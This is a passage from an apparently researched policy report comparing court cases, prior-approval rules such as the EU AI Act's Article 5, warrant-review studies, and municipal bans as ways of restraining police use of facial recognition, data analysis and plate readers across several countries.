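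The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2023), the official publication of the ruling, declares Hamburg's provision void. Hesse's police, however, were already using their platform thousands of times a year, so the judges let them continue under tighter limits until 30 September 2023, the deadline for the state to pass a new law. Hesse's parliament passed one that summer, and the police kept the software.

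Other states also learned from the ruling. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised a legal basis for his state's planned analysis system, VeRA, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports. He stressed that the court had allowed automated analysis in principle. Bavaria's law took effect in 2024. VeRA also runs on Palantir software. As in Britain after *Bridges*, officials used a judgment against the police to design a system more likely to survive in court.

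But GFF could go back to the same court. It challenged Hesse's new provision, a similar law in North Rhine-Westphalia and, in July 2025, Bavaria's law. All three cases were undecided that summer. The court can strike down the new laws too if they don't meet the 2023 standard, but the police can use the systems until it rules.

### Nikolay Glukhin and the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then worth about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

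Glukhin lost his appeal in Russia and complained to the European Court of Human Rights. He couldn't prove directly that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges accepted that the police had used it, partly because there was no other good explanation for how quickly they found him, and the government did not expressly deny it.

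The European Court of Human Rights' *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor* (2023) reports a unanimous finding that Russia had violated a protester's rights to private life and freedom of expression. The judges objected mainly that Russian law set no real limits on face recognition and that the police had used it against a peaceful protester. They did not hold that police may never use it. They awarded the protester €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

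That is about 35 times the fine, but there is no sign that Russia has paid. The Council of Europe, which the court is part of, had expelled Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. The court could still rule on events from 2019, but Russia had passed a law in June 2022 saying it would not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March that year.

By August 2023 activists knew of at least 595 cases in which the Russian authorities had used face recognition against dissenters, including 141 in which police detained someone who had not yet done anything. These cases show that Glukhin's arrest was part of a much larger practice, but most must have come before the July judgment, so they can't show how Russia reacted to it. There is no evidence that the ruling reduced the practice. In March 2024 Moscow police reportedly used camera footage to find and detain people who had attended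 the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

The judgment may matter more in countries that still obey the court, because lawyers can now cite it against any Council of Europe government that uses face recognition on protesters without clear rules.

### What inspectors found in Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires began using live face recognition in 2019 to find fugitives on a national list of wanted suspects. City rules limited the system to people on that list and required the authorities to destroy the data once the court order for a search had ended.

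In 2020 the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital rights group, filed an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. The Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights organisation, joined the case. The claimants said that 141 of the 1,648 people the police had detained through the system, about one in 12, were not wanted for anything, according to Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023).

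Some errors came from the list rather than the software. When officials cleaned up the list in 2020, it shrank from 46,000 records to 33,000. Even when a camera identified someone correctly, police could still pursue a person no judge wanted.

During the lawsuit, experts examined the system's computers. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) describes two findings that the detentions alone could not have revealed. The city had sent the national identity registry almost ten million requests for biometric data, about 250 for each person on a wanted list of no more than about 40,000. The experts also found that someone had loaded 15,459 people who weren't on the list into the search system. The city therefore had no court order to look for them.

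Officials could have requested the same person's data many times, so ten million requests may cover fewer than ten million people. But it is hard to explain so many requests as a search for fugitives. The dispute had been about mistaken arrests until these figures provided evidence that officials had ignored the system's own rules. Ordinary residents would have had no way to find this out.

In April 2022 a judge, Roberto Gallardo, suspended Buenos Aires's facial recognition system after police detained a woman who should not have been on the list, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento*. In July the city's highest court removed him from the case and upheld the city's appeal against his order, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). Eight weeks later another judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that the city had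 introduced the system unconstitutionally.

An appeals court agreed in April 2023. Buenos Aires could not restart the system until it met a series of requirements, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023). Under this kind of order, claimants don't have to prove a new violation to keep the system off.

Amnesty International found that the system was still suspended in 2026. But it had run only from 2019 to 2020, so the litigation prevented the city from turning it back on rather than interrupting daily scanning in 2022.

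The city kept buying surveillance technology after the suspension. It has added drones, fixed and mobile cameras, and cameras in patrol cars, and refuses to say where the devices are. In November 2025 it also bought a licence for Clearview AI, an American service that searches more than 70 billion face images collected from the internet. Clearview is used to identify people after the fact, so it does not replace live scanning. Amnesty International could not establish how the national government uses its own Clearview licence, and the city's purchase alone doesn't show how many searches the city runs.

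Brodersen (2025), in *Reconocimiento facial*, reports that several Argentine provinces are also introducing systems like the one the judges suspended. The ruling binds only the city, so campaigners would have to sue each province separately and might not get the same access to its computers.

### A win and a loss in France

In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net won a case about a small face recognition trial but lost one about a tool that police use every day. In December 2018 the regional government around Marseille and Nice approved a trial of face recognition gates at two secondary schools. La Quadrature du Net sued, together with a human rights league, a parents' federation and a teachers' union.

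The administrative court in Marseille annulled the decision on 27 February 2020. It held that the region had no power to make it and that pupils could not freely consent, because they were under the school's authority. The region had also failed to show that badge checks would not be enough. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had already advised against the trial, and the region did not install the system permanently.

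The second case concerned the TAJ, a national police file on criminal investigations. It includes photographs of suspects, which officers can search with face recognition. La Quadrature du Net challenged the 2012 decree that created the file, but on 26 April 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected its claim. The judges reasoned that the file was too big for officers to compare the photographs by hand, so they needed the software.

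This reasoning favours the largest databases, because the more people a police force photographs, the harder it is to do without software. La Quadrature du Net's *The Council of State saves massive use of facial recognition* (2022) calls the ruling "a stinging defeat". The legality of these searches was an open question before the case, but the police can now cite a decision by the country's highest administrative court.

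The group then filed a complaint with the CNIL on behalf of 15,248 people. It also reports that officers photograph people's faces at street checks and that a name often then appears on the officer's phone. In April 2025 left-wing members of the National Assembly proposed a bill to ban face recognition altogether (Martin, Panot and colleagues, 2025, *Proposition de loi visant à l’interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale*), but police face searches have continued.

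### Waiting in Telangana

Police stopped S.Q. Masood, an activist in the Indian city of Hyderabad, on his way home during the 2021 lockdown. They told him to take off his mask and photographed him over his objections, according to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*. He feared they would add the picture to a facial recognition database. Telangana, which includes Hyderabad, had more facial recognition systems than any other Indian state.

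Masood asked the state's High Court to rule that police could not use the technology without a valid law. He had a serious argument, because India's Supreme Court had held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right and that any intrusion on it needs a legal basis. In January 2022 the High Court told the state to respond (Bar and Bench's *Telangana High Court notice to state on plea challenging use of facial*).

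The police commissioner's reply became public a year later. In it, he described the software as a standalone tool for preventing crime and finding suspects and missing people (MediaNama, 2023). The case appears to have had no final ruling since then, and nothing has stopped the police from using the software. Because they had already installed it, the delay of almost five years has had much the same practical effect for them as a win.

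### Why some tools stopped and others did not

The table compares the eight outcomes. Hamburg and Hesse appear separately because the German court treated them differently.

| Place and tool | In regular use when the court ruled? | What the court did | Damages | What happened to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, SyRI | No, five projects since 2015 | Removed its legal basis | None | SyRI ended, but similar profiling continued |
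| Hamburg, data analysis | No | Declared the power void | None | Had never started |
| Hesse, data analysis | Yes | Set a deadline for a new law | None | Continued under a new law |
| Moscow, face recognition | Yes | Found two violations | €9,800 awarded, no sign of payment | Continued |
| Buenos Aires, live face recognition | No, idle since 2020 | Suspended it until the city met conditions | None | Still off in 2026, but the city bought Clearview |
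| Marseille and Nice, school gates | No, a planned trial | Annulled the decision | None | Ended |
| France, police face searches | Yes | Rejected the claim | None | Continued |
| Telangana, face recognition | Yes | No ruling known | None | Continued |

None of the tools in regular use stopped, and the four that ended or stayed off were trials, new powers or systems the government was barely using. Hamburg and Hesse are the best comparison, because one court considered both laws on the same day and found the same fault in them. Hesse's police had come to rely on their software, and the judges gave the state time to rewrite its law. Judges may be less willing to disrupt daily police work, and governments will fight harder to keep a tool that their officers use. With only eight outcomes, some of this pattern could be chance, but it suggests that lawsuits are much more likely to stop a tool if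 campaigners sue early.

Individuals usually have a reason to sue only after a tool has harmed them, and by then officers may already depend on it. Organisations can challenge a law before anyone uses it, as GFF did in Hamburg, if the courts let them. American standing rules make such early challenges difficult.

The form of the remedy also matters. In Buenos Aires the system stays off until the city meets the conditions, so delay hurts the government. In Hesse the police could keep using their software until the deadline, and a new law was enough to let them continue after that. Glukhin won money and a ruling that Russia had violated his rights, but neither would have required Moscow to remove any cameras, even if Russia had complied with the judgment.

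Even a broad court order bans only the practices it defines. The Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI but not the data sharing it relied on. Judges in Buenos Aires suspended a system for finding fugitives in live video, but their order does not clearly cover searches of saved photographs. The Memphis decree avoided this problem by banning political spying by any method.

Technical evidence seems to matter more after a case is won than in winning it. The Dutch claimants won because the government kept its model secret, and the German claimants could rely mostly on the text of the laws. After the rulings, Buenos Aires would have to explain 15,459 unauthorised entries to anyone who asked why it should be trusted to restart its system. The Dutch government never had to show what its risk model did, so the public did not learn that similar profiling had continued until journalists discovered it.

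Russia's lack of independent courts explains why Glukhin's win changed so little there, but court independence doesn't explain the other results. French and German judges are independent, yet French police kept their face searches unchanged while Hesse had to rewrite its law. In Buenos Aires, the highest court removed the first judge from the case, but the claimants still won before another.

Organisations that can afford to return to court are probably most useful against governments that comply with judgments only on paper. GFF could challenge Hesse's rewritten law because it had the lawyers, the money and a court that would hear it again. An individual claimant who has won after four years has little reason to sue again, especially if the government has changed only the name of the system or the law behind it.

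## Does requiring permission in advance work better?

Lawsuits were most likely to stop a surveillance tool that police had hardly begun to use, such as Hamburg's data analysis or the face recognition gates at two French schools. Requiring permission in advance is meant to ensure that someone decides whether to allow each tool at that early stage, before officers come to rely on it.

Permission can cover a whole tool or a single use of it. A council, legislature or regulator can approve a tool before an agency buys it or switches it on. A judge, an independent body or a senior officer can approve a single use, such as a face search or an afternoon of live scanning. A government can require either kind of permission without the other. Police in Tulsa County had access to Flock's database, so a deputy could look up a month of a driver's movements without asking anyone.

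Both kinds of permission could do things that damages can't. People have to find out about surveillance before they can sue over it, but an agency that needs permission has to ask even if nobody else knows. The request can also come before the agency has spent any money, and the person who decides doesn't yet know what the search will find. Judge Sara Hill had to throw out a large amount of methamphetamine as evidence to rule against the Tulsa deputy. A judge hearing his request beforehand would have had little more than a California license plate to consider.

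The wrongful arrests show the main weakness of requiring permission in advance. A judge or magistrate approved the warrants to arrest Robert Williams, Robert Dillon and Alain Osorio. The victims say the police left out the facts that made the matches doubtful. A careless approval can even leave a victim worse off, because a warrant usually protects the officer from a damages claim.

### Live face recognition under the EU's AI Act

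The most detailed permission rule for live face recognition is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes it as a general prohibition with three narrow exceptions. Police who want to scan faces live in a public place have to meet five conditions:

1. They need one of three purposes. They may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may scan to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack. And they may look for suspects in serious crimes on a list attached to the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to the recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the threshold helps to ensure that the offence is serious enough to justify live scanning.
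2. Their country must have passed a law that allows this use. A state can permit fewer purposes than the Act does, or none.
3. They must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They must also limit the scanning to a particular time, place and set of people.
4. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use, and the decision is binding. In an emergency police can start first, but they must ask within 24 hours, as *Prohibited AI Practices* explains. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.
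5. They must notify national regulators of each use. The regulators report to the European Commission every year, and the Commission publishes the totals.

As written, the emergency exception is narrow. It must be "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval before starting, according to *Recital 35*, part of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The EU rule's list of permitted purposes probably restrains the police more than the need for a judge's approval does. London's Metropolitan Police scan crime hotspots using watchlists of about 15,000 names. Scanning an area because it has a high crime rate is not one of the three purposes, so under the rule the force would have to cut its lists down to suspects in serious crimes, victims and missing people before asking a judge for approval.

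Article 5 also has gaps, since it covers only live scanning and searches made after a short delay. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts these uses with "post" systems, which search material such as recorded CCTV footage under looser rules. The Act does not cover national security work, and each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

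### What governments did with the exceptions

The German state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 to allow live face recognition. Police in Frankfurt began using it around the main station in July 2025, and they need a judge's order to search for someone. Hesse had also rewritten its law to keep its data analysis platform, so it seems able to create a legal basis for tools its police want.

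In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. The penalty was a fine, but Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lets police use real-time face recognition to identify suspects only for crimes punishable by at least four years in prison. Critics argued that the Hungarian law broke EU rules. However, Article 5's limit does not apply if police search recorded pictures of a march some time later.

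The Czech police had used live face recognition at Prague's airport since 2018, but turned it off in August 2025, six months after Article 5 took effect. Iuridicum Remedium, a Czech digital rights group that had campaigned against the system, credits the Act for the shutdown. This is one airport, but none of the foreign court cases stopped a tool that police were using regularly. The requirement for a national law may explain the difference. The Czech police needed a law before they could continue, while the German court had given Hesse time to pass one.

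The evidence from Hesse and the Czech Republic doesn't show how strict the judges are. That will be clear only once the Commission's yearly totals include how many requests the authorities refuse.

### Searches of saved pictures

The AI Act is more lenient about searches of saved pictures, which are much more common. Police who use face recognition to look for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval from a judge or an administrative authority, and they can ask up to 48 hours after starting. They don't need approval to identify an unknown suspect for the first time if they rely on objective facts linked directly to the crime. Detroit police were trying to identify an unknown suspect when a search of a shop's video produced Robert Williams's name.

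Even this weaker rule has not taken effect. The EU has postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including this one, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the European digital rights network EDRi, notes that states can set stricter limits on these searches or ban them, and that campaigners can still go to court over a national law that authorises them.

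### How closely do judges read requests?

The best evidence on how judges treat police requests comes from Utah, where officers apply for search warrants online and the system records when a judge opens and decides each application. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. According to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), it is the largest quantitative study of warrants so far, and there have been only four others in 45 years.

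Judges approved 93 percent of the warrant applications on the first attempt and 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Electronic filing may not explain the short reviews, since a 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings found a median of two minutes and 12 seconds.

De Figueiredo and colleagues looked more closely at 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. The median review lasted 43 seconds, and the median statement of facts was 438 words long, which would take about 105 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Overall, they conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved.

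Some of these warrants involved tracking. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) found that a judge had spent 34 seconds on a five-page request to put a GPS tracker on a suspected drug dealer's car. Court officials told the newspaper that a quick review could be reasonable if the judge had read an earlier version, or if an officer had sent several requests with the same facts. About half of the one-minute warrants closely resembled another application, but allowing for these explanations barely changed the overall results. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study had inaccuracies and problems with its methods.

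### Careful police or careless judges?

A high approval rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose police send a judge 100 requests and two of them are bad. A judge who catches both approves 98 percent. If 20 are bad and the judge catches only two, the rate is still 98 percent.

Within the same Utah district, some judges approved nearly every warrant request and others fewer than 80 percent. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held back a request until a more favourable judge came on shift. They would have no reason to do this if every request were sound and every judge careful. The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. Most seemed justified, though several had very thin grounds or were too broad.

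Police are probably fairly careful, but judges probably decide too quickly. Jotwell's review of the study says other states probably have the same shortcomings.

The available figures for secret surveillance in the United States are even more lopsided. They come from official reports to Congress and the public.

| Who decided | Requests | Refused | Changed or sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah judges, search warrants, 2017–2020 | 33,465 | About 2 percent in the end | About 6 percent refused at first |
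| Federal and state judges, wiretaps, 2014–2015 | 7,703 | 1 | No total |
| Foreign intelligence court, 1979–2012 | More than 33,900 | About a dozen | No total |
| Foreign intelligence court, 2017 | 1,614 | 26 in full, 50 in part | 391 |

Wiretaps best support the view that judges approve most requests because applicants are careful. Federal law requires investigators to explain why ordinary methods won't work, and a senior prosecutor has to approve the request before a judge sees it. The average wiretap also cost about $42,000 in 2015, so few agencies would want one on a hunch. A face search or a plate search costs almost nothing, so requests for those would probably be weaker.

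The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears government requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists. In 2017 its judges refused or changed about 29 percent of requests, which suggests that the court is not the rubber stamp critics often call it. But judges who hear only from the government depend on its honesty. The court approved all four of the FBI's applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them.

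Prior approval may also work partly because defendants can challenge the search later. According to its abstract, the law review article *Zealous Officers and Neutral Magistrates* argues that magistrates routinely approve boilerplate requests within minutes, but that professional police departments train officers in search law and discipline them when a mistake leads a court to exclude evidence. If this training and discipline are why applications are mostly good, prior approval relies on the threat of later challenges, which the good-faith exception reduces for officers who have a warrant.

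Having to apply may still deter police more than the judge's review does. The Tulsa deputy only had to type a few words before he searched Flock's database. He might not have bothered if he had been required to write a page explaining why he needed a month of a stranger's travel history. Approval rates don't measure this effect because they leave out the requests that officers never make.

Careful review would also take a lot of judges. British police run about 25,000 retrospective face searches each month. Reviewing them at Utah's three minutes each would take 1,250 hours a month, or about eight judges working full time. At half an hour each, it would take more than 80 judges. If a government requires approval for every search but doesn't pay for the extra judges, each review will probably last about three minutes.

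One proposed reform in Utah was to make judges explain in writing why they approved a warrant (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). That would slow them down, but it wouldn't show them what an officer had left out of the application. For face recognition, showing judges the search records that Detroit's police must now keep would help more.

### When a city council has to vote

About two dozen American cities and counties have passed ordinances that require elected officials to approve surveillance tools. Typically, the police write a report on what a tool does and whom it could harm, and propose rules for its use. Residents comment, the council votes, and the police report back every year.

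Oakland's 2018 ordinance is one of the strongest laws requiring permission in advance. It covers grants, donated equipment and data-sharing agreements as well as purchases, and police need a vote even to accept a free trial. Anyone can ask a court to enforce the ordinance, so a resident doesn't have to prove that a camera recorded them.

Councils seem to refuse very few requests. San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022, after residents learned that police were using cameras in the city's streetlights. The following year the city's privacy board opposed a plan for 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers, but the council approved it. In December 2025 Oakland's council approved a Flock contract worth about $2 million over its privacy commission's objections. Seattle's council took years to review the tools that city departments already owned, and mostly approved them with conditions.

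As with judges, a low refusal rate doesn't prove that the votes have no effect. A police chief may drop an idea that would go badly at a public hearing, or agree to shorter data storage to win votes. But the councils still answer to the same voters. If most residents want plate readers, an approval requirement lets them have plate readers, with better rules. Levinson's point about damages applies here too, and it suggests that the ordinances are better at exposing unpopular surveillance than at protecting a minority from surveillance that most residents support.

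Reviewing tools in advance takes substantial staff time. San Diego found about 300 tools that might need review. If, for illustration, each report took one employee a month to write and take through hearings, the full list would take that person 25 years. The city postponed its deadline for reviewing existing tools by three years and then exempted many of them. It would have made more sense to start with the few tools that can identify or follow people.

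New York City has a less demanding rule. Its 2020 law makes the police publish a policy for each surveillance tool and take comments, but the council doesn't vote on the policy and nobody else can reject the tool. The police published 36 policies, which the city's inspector general criticised in 2022 for using general language and grouping different tools together. New Yorkers do now know more about what the police own.

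Police can also get around an approval rule by using someone else's cameras. New Orleans allowed face searches only for particular suspects in violent crimes and required reports to the council. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers had been receiving live face recognition alerts from a private camera network. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, and the police chief had paused them before the story ran. An ordinance that covered data from outside suppliers would have forbidden this more clearly, but the council would still have needed someone to discover it.

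### State laws on face searches

Some states control how police use face recognition once they have it. The most common rule forbids police to make an arrest based on a match alone. The Osorio ruling takes the same position, and New Jersey's bill on arrest warrants is similar. The Markup's *These Wrongly Arrested Black Men Say a California Bill Would Let Police* (2024) argues that such rules sometimes make no difference. In its example, police near Baltimore wrongly arrested Alonzo Sawyer and held him for nine days. They had shown the picture to his probation officer, who agreed that it was Sawyer, so they were no longer relying on the match alone.

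Other states require permission before the search. Massachusetts police generally need a court order, and Montana police need a warrant. Maine went further in 2021 with a law that bars most government use of face recognition and lets police request searches only for serious crimes. According to the ACLU of Maine, requests under the bill would go through the Bureau of Motor Vehicles, which would keep data on them, and a match alone would not be probable cause.

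None of these search rules would clearly have protected Robert Williams. The police had video of a thief stealing watches, which gave them a good reason to search for him, and any careful judge would probably have allowed it. But the search returned Williams instead. When the police request a search, they don't know whose name will come up, so the judge cannot consider whether that person is a likely suspect.

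Requiring permission before a face search is therefore better at stopping searches that police should never run, such as an officer identifying a protester or an ex-girlfriend, than at protecting lookalikes. Protecting them requires a check by someone who sees all the evidence, after the search and before the arrest. In a plate search, however, the officer already knows which car to look up, so a judge can ask in advance whether the police have any reason to follow its driver.

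*License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026) describes two bills on plate readers before New Jersey's legislature. A5637 deals with warrants, sharing and deletion after 90 days. A5483 would require public audits and deletion after two days. The two-day limit would protect most drivers more than a warrant requirement would, because it would limit what anyone could find, whatever their reason for searching. At the rate Norfolk's cameras recorded the two residents who sued, a two-day store would hold about five sightings of a car instead of 40 to 60.

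Two other bills would start with only a study. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports that the attorney general would examine how police use face recognition and AI, and then recommend statewide policies. The sponsors sensibly want to understand current use before they choose restrictions, but police could keep using the software during the study, even if it were delayed. *NJ lawmakers debate cops' use of facial-recognition tech* (Nelson) describes an earlier New Jersey bill that would have made towns hold public hearings before their police used any version of the technology. A delay in those hearings would have kept police from using it.

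In September 2026 lawmakers revived a bill that would require Congress to explicitly approve federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). If the bill passed, an app like Mobile Fortify would need a vote, and its opponents would not have to find a plaintiff with standing.

### Britain's proposed watchdog

The British government plans to replace the current patchwork of rules with a single law. When it consulted on this, it asked whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. Liberty, which had backed Edward Bridges, argued for a system inspired by the EU's, with a short list of purposes in legislation and independent authorisation.

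The government responded in November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promised specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and an independent body to monitor compliance. Its press release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds a statutory code of practice and independent testing for bias. In extreme cases, enforcement action by the independent body could lead a court to bar a force from using the technology. The press release does not commit the government to having anyone outside the police approve individual deployments.

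This would still be better than relying on individual claimants. A watchdog could inspect a police force's records without waiting for someone like Shaun Thompson to be stopped, and it could go to court without a victim. But it would act after a force had broken the rules, and probably only if the breach was serious. It might also hesitate to seek an order against a tool that ministers have called the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching.

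The government also says that police will be able to use live face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. Whether that is stricter than the Met's hotspot rule depends on the length of the watchlist. The list has about 15,000 names in a city of nine million, or roughly one Londoner in 600. If those people were spread evenly, a crowd of 6,000 would include about ten of them. The cameras in Harlesden scanned about 6,000 faces and raised eight correct alerts. An officer could therefore reasonably believe that a wanted person might be on almost any busy street in London.

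William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular technology is acceptable, how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). Parliament will have to settle these points in the Police Reform Bill, which EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) says will apply to England and Wales.

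Meanwhile the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans. Police forces will probably be scanning many more faces by the time the law takes effect, and members of Parliament will be voting on a tool that officers already depend on. Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports that Scotland's government, by contrast, wants to make sure the technology is lawful before police deploy it.

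## Do bans and moratoria last?

Elected officials can also ban a tool, either permanently or until a set date. San Francisco was the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. Its Board of Supervisors passed the ban by eight votes to one on 14 May 2019. Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use* notes that the ban exempted the airport and the port. Private businesses could still use the software, and police could still use footage from private cameras.

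Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley passed bans later that year. About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020 and five more passed them in 2021, but no others did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Yu and Wessler's more recent count is above 20. The two counts may rest on different definitions of a ban, but they suggest most of the early bans have survived.

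| Ban | Start | End | Why it ended or survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, city departments | 2019 | Still in force in July 2026 | Never repealed, though voters loosened other surveillance rules in 2024 |
| Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley | 2019 | None known | No known repeal |
| California, officers' cameras | January 2020 | January 2023 | Reached its end date, and a bill to make it permanent failed |
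| Vermont, police | October 2020 | None known | Lasts until the legislature authorises use; one exception since 2021 |
| New Orleans, police | December 2020 | July 2022 | Council repealed it after homicides rose |
| Virginia, local police | July 2021 | July 2022 | Legislature replaced it with conditions |
| Italy, cameras in public places | December 2021 | Extended in 2023 to 31 December 2025 | EU rules on live scanning have applied since February 2025 |

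### Why some bans ended early

Violent crime rose during the pandemic, and police said facial recognition bans made it harder to solve. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, reported that homicides in New Orleans had risen 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two. Companies that sell the software were also lobbying harder.

Repealing the ban did little for New Orleans detectives at first. Politico examined police records covering nearly a year after the repeal and counted 15 completed face searches. Nine found no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and only one search led to an arrest. With numbers that small, neither the ban nor its repeal can have had much effect on the city's murder rate.

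Virginia's new law lets police use face recognition for listed purposes. The software must score at least 98 percent in a federal accuracy test, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest. The one-year ban may have helped produce stricter conditions than Virginia would otherwise have had.

Supporters of a ban with an end date must pass a new law to keep it, while a ban without one stays until opponents repeal it. California's facial recognition ban had an end date, and an attempt to make it permanent failed in 2022, as CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reports. Two bills considered in 2023 also failed to become law. One, from a sponsor of the original ban, would have let police use the software under conditions, and a rival bill backed by the ACLU would have banned it until 2034 (Biometric Update covered both).

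Vermont's ban has no end date. Police can't use face recognition until the legislature authorises it, and so far legislators have made one notable exception, for investigating the sexual exploitation of children. Virginia's ban worked the same way, but lawmakers there authorised police use within a year. A ban like this stays in force if lawmakers do nothing, but a majority that wants police to have the tool can still lift it.

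California's ban stopped a tool that police were using regularly, which none of the foreign court cases did. For years, officers around San Diego had used about 1,300 phones and tablets to photograph people and compare the pictures with mugshots. The ban covered both handheld and body-worn cameras, and the programme stopped when the ban took effect.

Italy's moratorium covered face recognition cameras run by cities or private companies in public places, but it exempted courts and prosecutors and let police use the technology if the data protection authority approved. Parliament extended it once, to the end of 2025. Renewal matters less now because the EU's AI Act requires a national law before police can scan crowds live. In September 2025 the Italian parliament authorised the government to write rules on police use of AI, which may provide that legal basis.

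### Asking the police next door

A city ban binds only that city's departments, not the county sheriff, the state police or federal agents. By January 2021, police were already describing loopholes in the bans, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021).

In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in two cities with bans had turned to other forces for help. Austin officers had received the results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring department since their city's 2020 ban, and San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five. The San Francisco police later admitted to getting round the ban six times, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

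These numbers are minimums, because outsiders learn of such requests only through leaks and public records. Still, Miami's police ran 2,500 face searches between 2020 and 2024, in a city about half the size of Austin. Even if Austin's true figure were ten times the known one, its police would have used the technology far less than Miami's. A ban that police sometimes get around can therefore still limit how much they use a tool, which neither Robert Williams's settlement nor the British judgments clearly did.

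Private camera networks are a larger gap in bans. In New Orleans, live alerts from a private network contributed to more than twice as many arrests as the number of official searches in Politico's records. The city had already replaced its ban with narrow rules by then, but a ban on police software would also have missed these alerts unless it covered information from outsiders. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, went further than other cities by extending its ban to private businesses (Akin Gump, *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*).

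Banning one tool also doesn't stop a city from buying others. In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police try new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) describes the drones, plate readers and $10 million control centre the city has since acquired. Cushing's *License plate readers* reports that a police audit in May 2026 found 299 improper searches of the city's plate data on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies. The police said this was 0.005 percent of all inquiries over about a year, which implies a total of roughly six million, many of them probably automatic.

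### Has anyone enforced a ban?

The bans differ in what they let residents do about a violation. In San Francisco a resident must first notify the city, which then has 30 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the resident can seek a court order. Three local governments let defendants exclude evidence obtained in breach of their surveillance ordinances, according to NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers. Portland, Oregon, lets people claim $1,000 for each day of a violation, and Portland, Maine, sets a minimum award of $1,000, according to a summary by the software vendor Sparkco.

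The best-documented attempt to use any of these remedies is a suit against San Francisco by Secure Justice, an Oakland non-profit. In 2021 the group obtained records showing that the city's police had sent face searches to police in neighbouring Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre. It notified the city and sued in July 2024 after, it says, the city did nothing. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) reports that the complaint also lists 42 cases in which the police did not give the notice the law requires.

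The plaintiff didn't have to find someone whom the police had misidentified, which is an advantage over the wrongful-arrest cases. But the suit was still going two years later, and EFF has also had to oppose a 2025 proposal to limit the right to sue.

### The retreat from plate readers

Many more American cities have abandoned plate readers than have ever banned face recognition. The Institute for Justice (2026), a non-profit law firm, lists 284 local governments that cancelled or declined to renew contracts between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. Tokson's figure of more than 80 cancellations is therefore much too low.

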